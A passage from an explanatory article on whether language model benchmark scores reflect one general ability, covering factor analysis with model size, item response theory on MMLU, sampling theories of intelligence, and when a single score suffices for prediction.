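Here $n$ is the number of parameters, $w$ measures how strongly size affects each factor, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of a model's abilities that size doesn't predict. The transformed score $x'$ accounts for guessing and for the flattening of scores near their limits. In this model, three factors replaced the dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Adding size also improved the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against complexity, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better), but measures with no penalty for complexity got slightly worse.

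Kearns concludes that the single general factor was illusory, but his own results don't support this well. Without size, the model with transformed scores gave nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to have split up the dominant factor, and such shares also depend on the rotation. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each subtask, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. (The number of parameters doesn't reflect how much data a model was trained on, so some of the remaining agreement may still be due to scale.)

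He also tested prediction by leaving out one subtask at a time. He fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on that subtask and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not significant ($p = 0.637$), and a single subtask accounts for about 70% of it. The poor result for size alone is more informative, because if the general factor were only size, scores on the other subtasks shouldn't predict the missing one so much better than size does.

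A general factor can be real even if it correlates with model size. Among schoolchildren aged 6 to 16, a general factor in arithmetic and vocabulary scores would largely follow age, because older children are better at both, but this wouldn't show that arithmetic and vocabulary are one ability. Similarly, larger models may be better at many things without a single ability producing all their scores.

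### Two abilities that correlate at 0.965

Total scores can hide differences between items, so some researchers analyse the individual answers. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, did this for 1,000 open-weight models and all 14,042 items of the multi-subject test MMLU. They used the two-parameter logistic model from item response theory:

$$\Pr[\text{model } j \text{ answers item } i \text{ correctly}] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

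The ability $\theta_j$ and the difficulty $b_i$ work as they do in the simpler model that Desai and colleagues used. The new parameter $a_i$ is the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply success depends on ability. If $a_i = 2$, a model one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a model one unit below it 12%. If $a_i = 0.5$, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item is much less useful for telling which model is better. The formula does not define what $\theta$ is, so a shortcut that works on most of the items will also raise it.

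Paquin and Jain then estimated two abilities for each model, one for STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and one for all others. The two correlated at 0.965. This version also predicted hidden answers better than a single ability did, but only by about 0.0003 units of log-likelihood per answer, so for most models MMLU comes close to measuring a single ability.

Even so, 11 of the 50 models with the highest total scores, or 22%, were not among the 50 best on STEM. This is unsurprising, because when two normally distributed abilities correlate at 0.965, roughly a fifth of the top 5% on one will miss the top 5% on the other. Most of these models will be close to the cut-off, so choosing the top 5% by the other ability instead of by STEM would lower their average STEM ability only slightly, from 2.06 to 1.99 standard deviations above the mean.

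The 22% displacement isn't specific to STEM either. When Paquin and Jain replaced the STEM items with an equal number of random items, the displacement was 14.4%, and with random groups of 19 whole subjects it was 22.4%. So they treat the 22% as a practical drawback, not as separate evidence for two abilities. Someone who needs a model for science can mostly avoid this drawback by looking at the STEM score, which comes from the same test run.

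The total score describes most of the models well but is least accurate for those that were trained differently. The gap between a model's two standardised abilities had a standard deviation of only 0.19, but for Qwen2-72B the gap was 0.88 in favour of STEM. Paquin and Jain say that the models with unusually high STEM ability were systematically ones tuned for reasoning.

Paquin and Jain also claim that MMLU mainly measures recall of facts, not reasoning, but their data support this much less well. The division into STEM and other subjects is a poor substitute for a division into reasoning and recall, since college biology requires a lot of recall, while formal logic, which counts as non-STEM, requires reasoning. Nine features of each question's wording together explained only 3.57% of the differences in difficulty. The feature designed to capture the depth of reasoning had almost the same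 effect in both groups of subjects (0.060 and 0.062). The only difference that survived their strictest check concerned the number of named people, places and other entities in a question.

The claim may still be right. Paquin and Jain cite Wang and colleagues, who found that prompting models to write out their reasoning didn't improve MMLU scores but helped a lot on the harder MMLU-Pro. This evidence is more direct because the comparison changes how much reasoning a model does while keeping the questions the same.

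### Why agreement across models doesn't show one ability within a model

A factor describes how models differ from one another, not what happens inside any of them. Krakauer makes this distinction with two terms from research on human intelligence. Psychometric *g* is the statistical regularity, and psychological *g* is a single capacity that causes it. Several theories accept psychometric *g* but deny psychological *g*. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed one in 1916, in which each test draws on a sample of many small abilities.

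Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills and each test uses a random 600 of them. Any two tests will share about 360 skills, so if each skill contributes equally to the scores, they will correlate at about $360/600 = 0.6$. A single factor will fit these correlations almost perfectly, even though there is no general ability.

For language models, the shared training recipes are a simpler explanation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all that work because customers want models that can do everything.

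Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data. Anthropic's Claude models stand out on this component because they were better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their general level would suggest. This fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. But the component was only borderline significant, and the argument depends on knowing how a company directed its training. The geometry experiment is more direct evidence that training can improve one ability and leave another almost unchanged.

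### When a new training method raises one part alone

The same problem affects predictions. In the earlier example, a score was the sum $S = T + P$, where $T$ is the points from the target ability and $P$ is the points from a shortcut. Suppose that in existing models, $T$ and $P$ each have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate at 0.95, because both grow as developers use more computing power. The total score then correlates at 0.99 with the target ability, so it looks like an excellent measure. A model that scores ten points higher than another has, on average, five more points from the target ability.

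Suppose a new training method adds ten points to $P$ and nothing to $T$. The old relationship predicts a five-point gain in the target ability, but the real gain is zero. A second score that depends on $T$ and $P$ in different proportions than the first does would reveal the mistake. Collecting more scores from existing models wouldn't reveal it, because none of them was trained with the new method.

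*Certifiable Evaluation* proves that if performance depends on $r$ separate capabilities, a benchmark with fewer than $r$ tasks can't guarantee anything useful about performance on unseen tasks. Averaging many tasks into one number has a similar effect, since it leaves one equation for $r$ unknowns. Predictions can still be good without a guarantee, as long as the capabilities keep rising together.

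The overall pattern has mostly held so far. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used older data to predict the scores of 27 models that were new at the time, and the error rose only slightly. This is good evidence that recent changes in training haven't disrupted the pattern, but it isn't evidence about a particular training run. A released model has usually been through many kinds of training aimed at many benchmarks, whereas an experiment often changes only one thing.

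### Uses for which one score is enough

One score is enough to follow progress over several years or to reduce hundreds of models to a shortlist, because the differences of interest are much larger than the errors and a few misplaced models do little harm. A score can also help decide which other tests to run. Suppose a company needs a model that gets at least 70% on some benchmark. If the model's predicted result from the single score is 95%, the company may reasonably skip the test if a mistake would have minor consequences. If the predicted result is 73%, it should run the test, because half of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions were off by more than 4.6 points.

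For the same reason, a general score is a poor guide to choosing between two leading models that are a few points apart. It is also risky for judging safety, where Desai and colleagues found weak or even negative correlations between benchmarks. A developer can't use a general score to tell whether a reward taught the target ability, because using it means assuming that its parts rise together, which is what the developer needs to check.

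Predictions from a general score can also show which results need an explanation. Suppose a model's other scores predict 60% on a mathematics benchmark, but it gets 85%. The extra 25 points could come from leaked questions, training aimed at that format, or a real gain in mathematics. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running a benchmark can reveal where a model fails and whether it may have seen the test data, even when its score is easy to predict. A sensible next step would be to retest the model on the same questions with new numbers.
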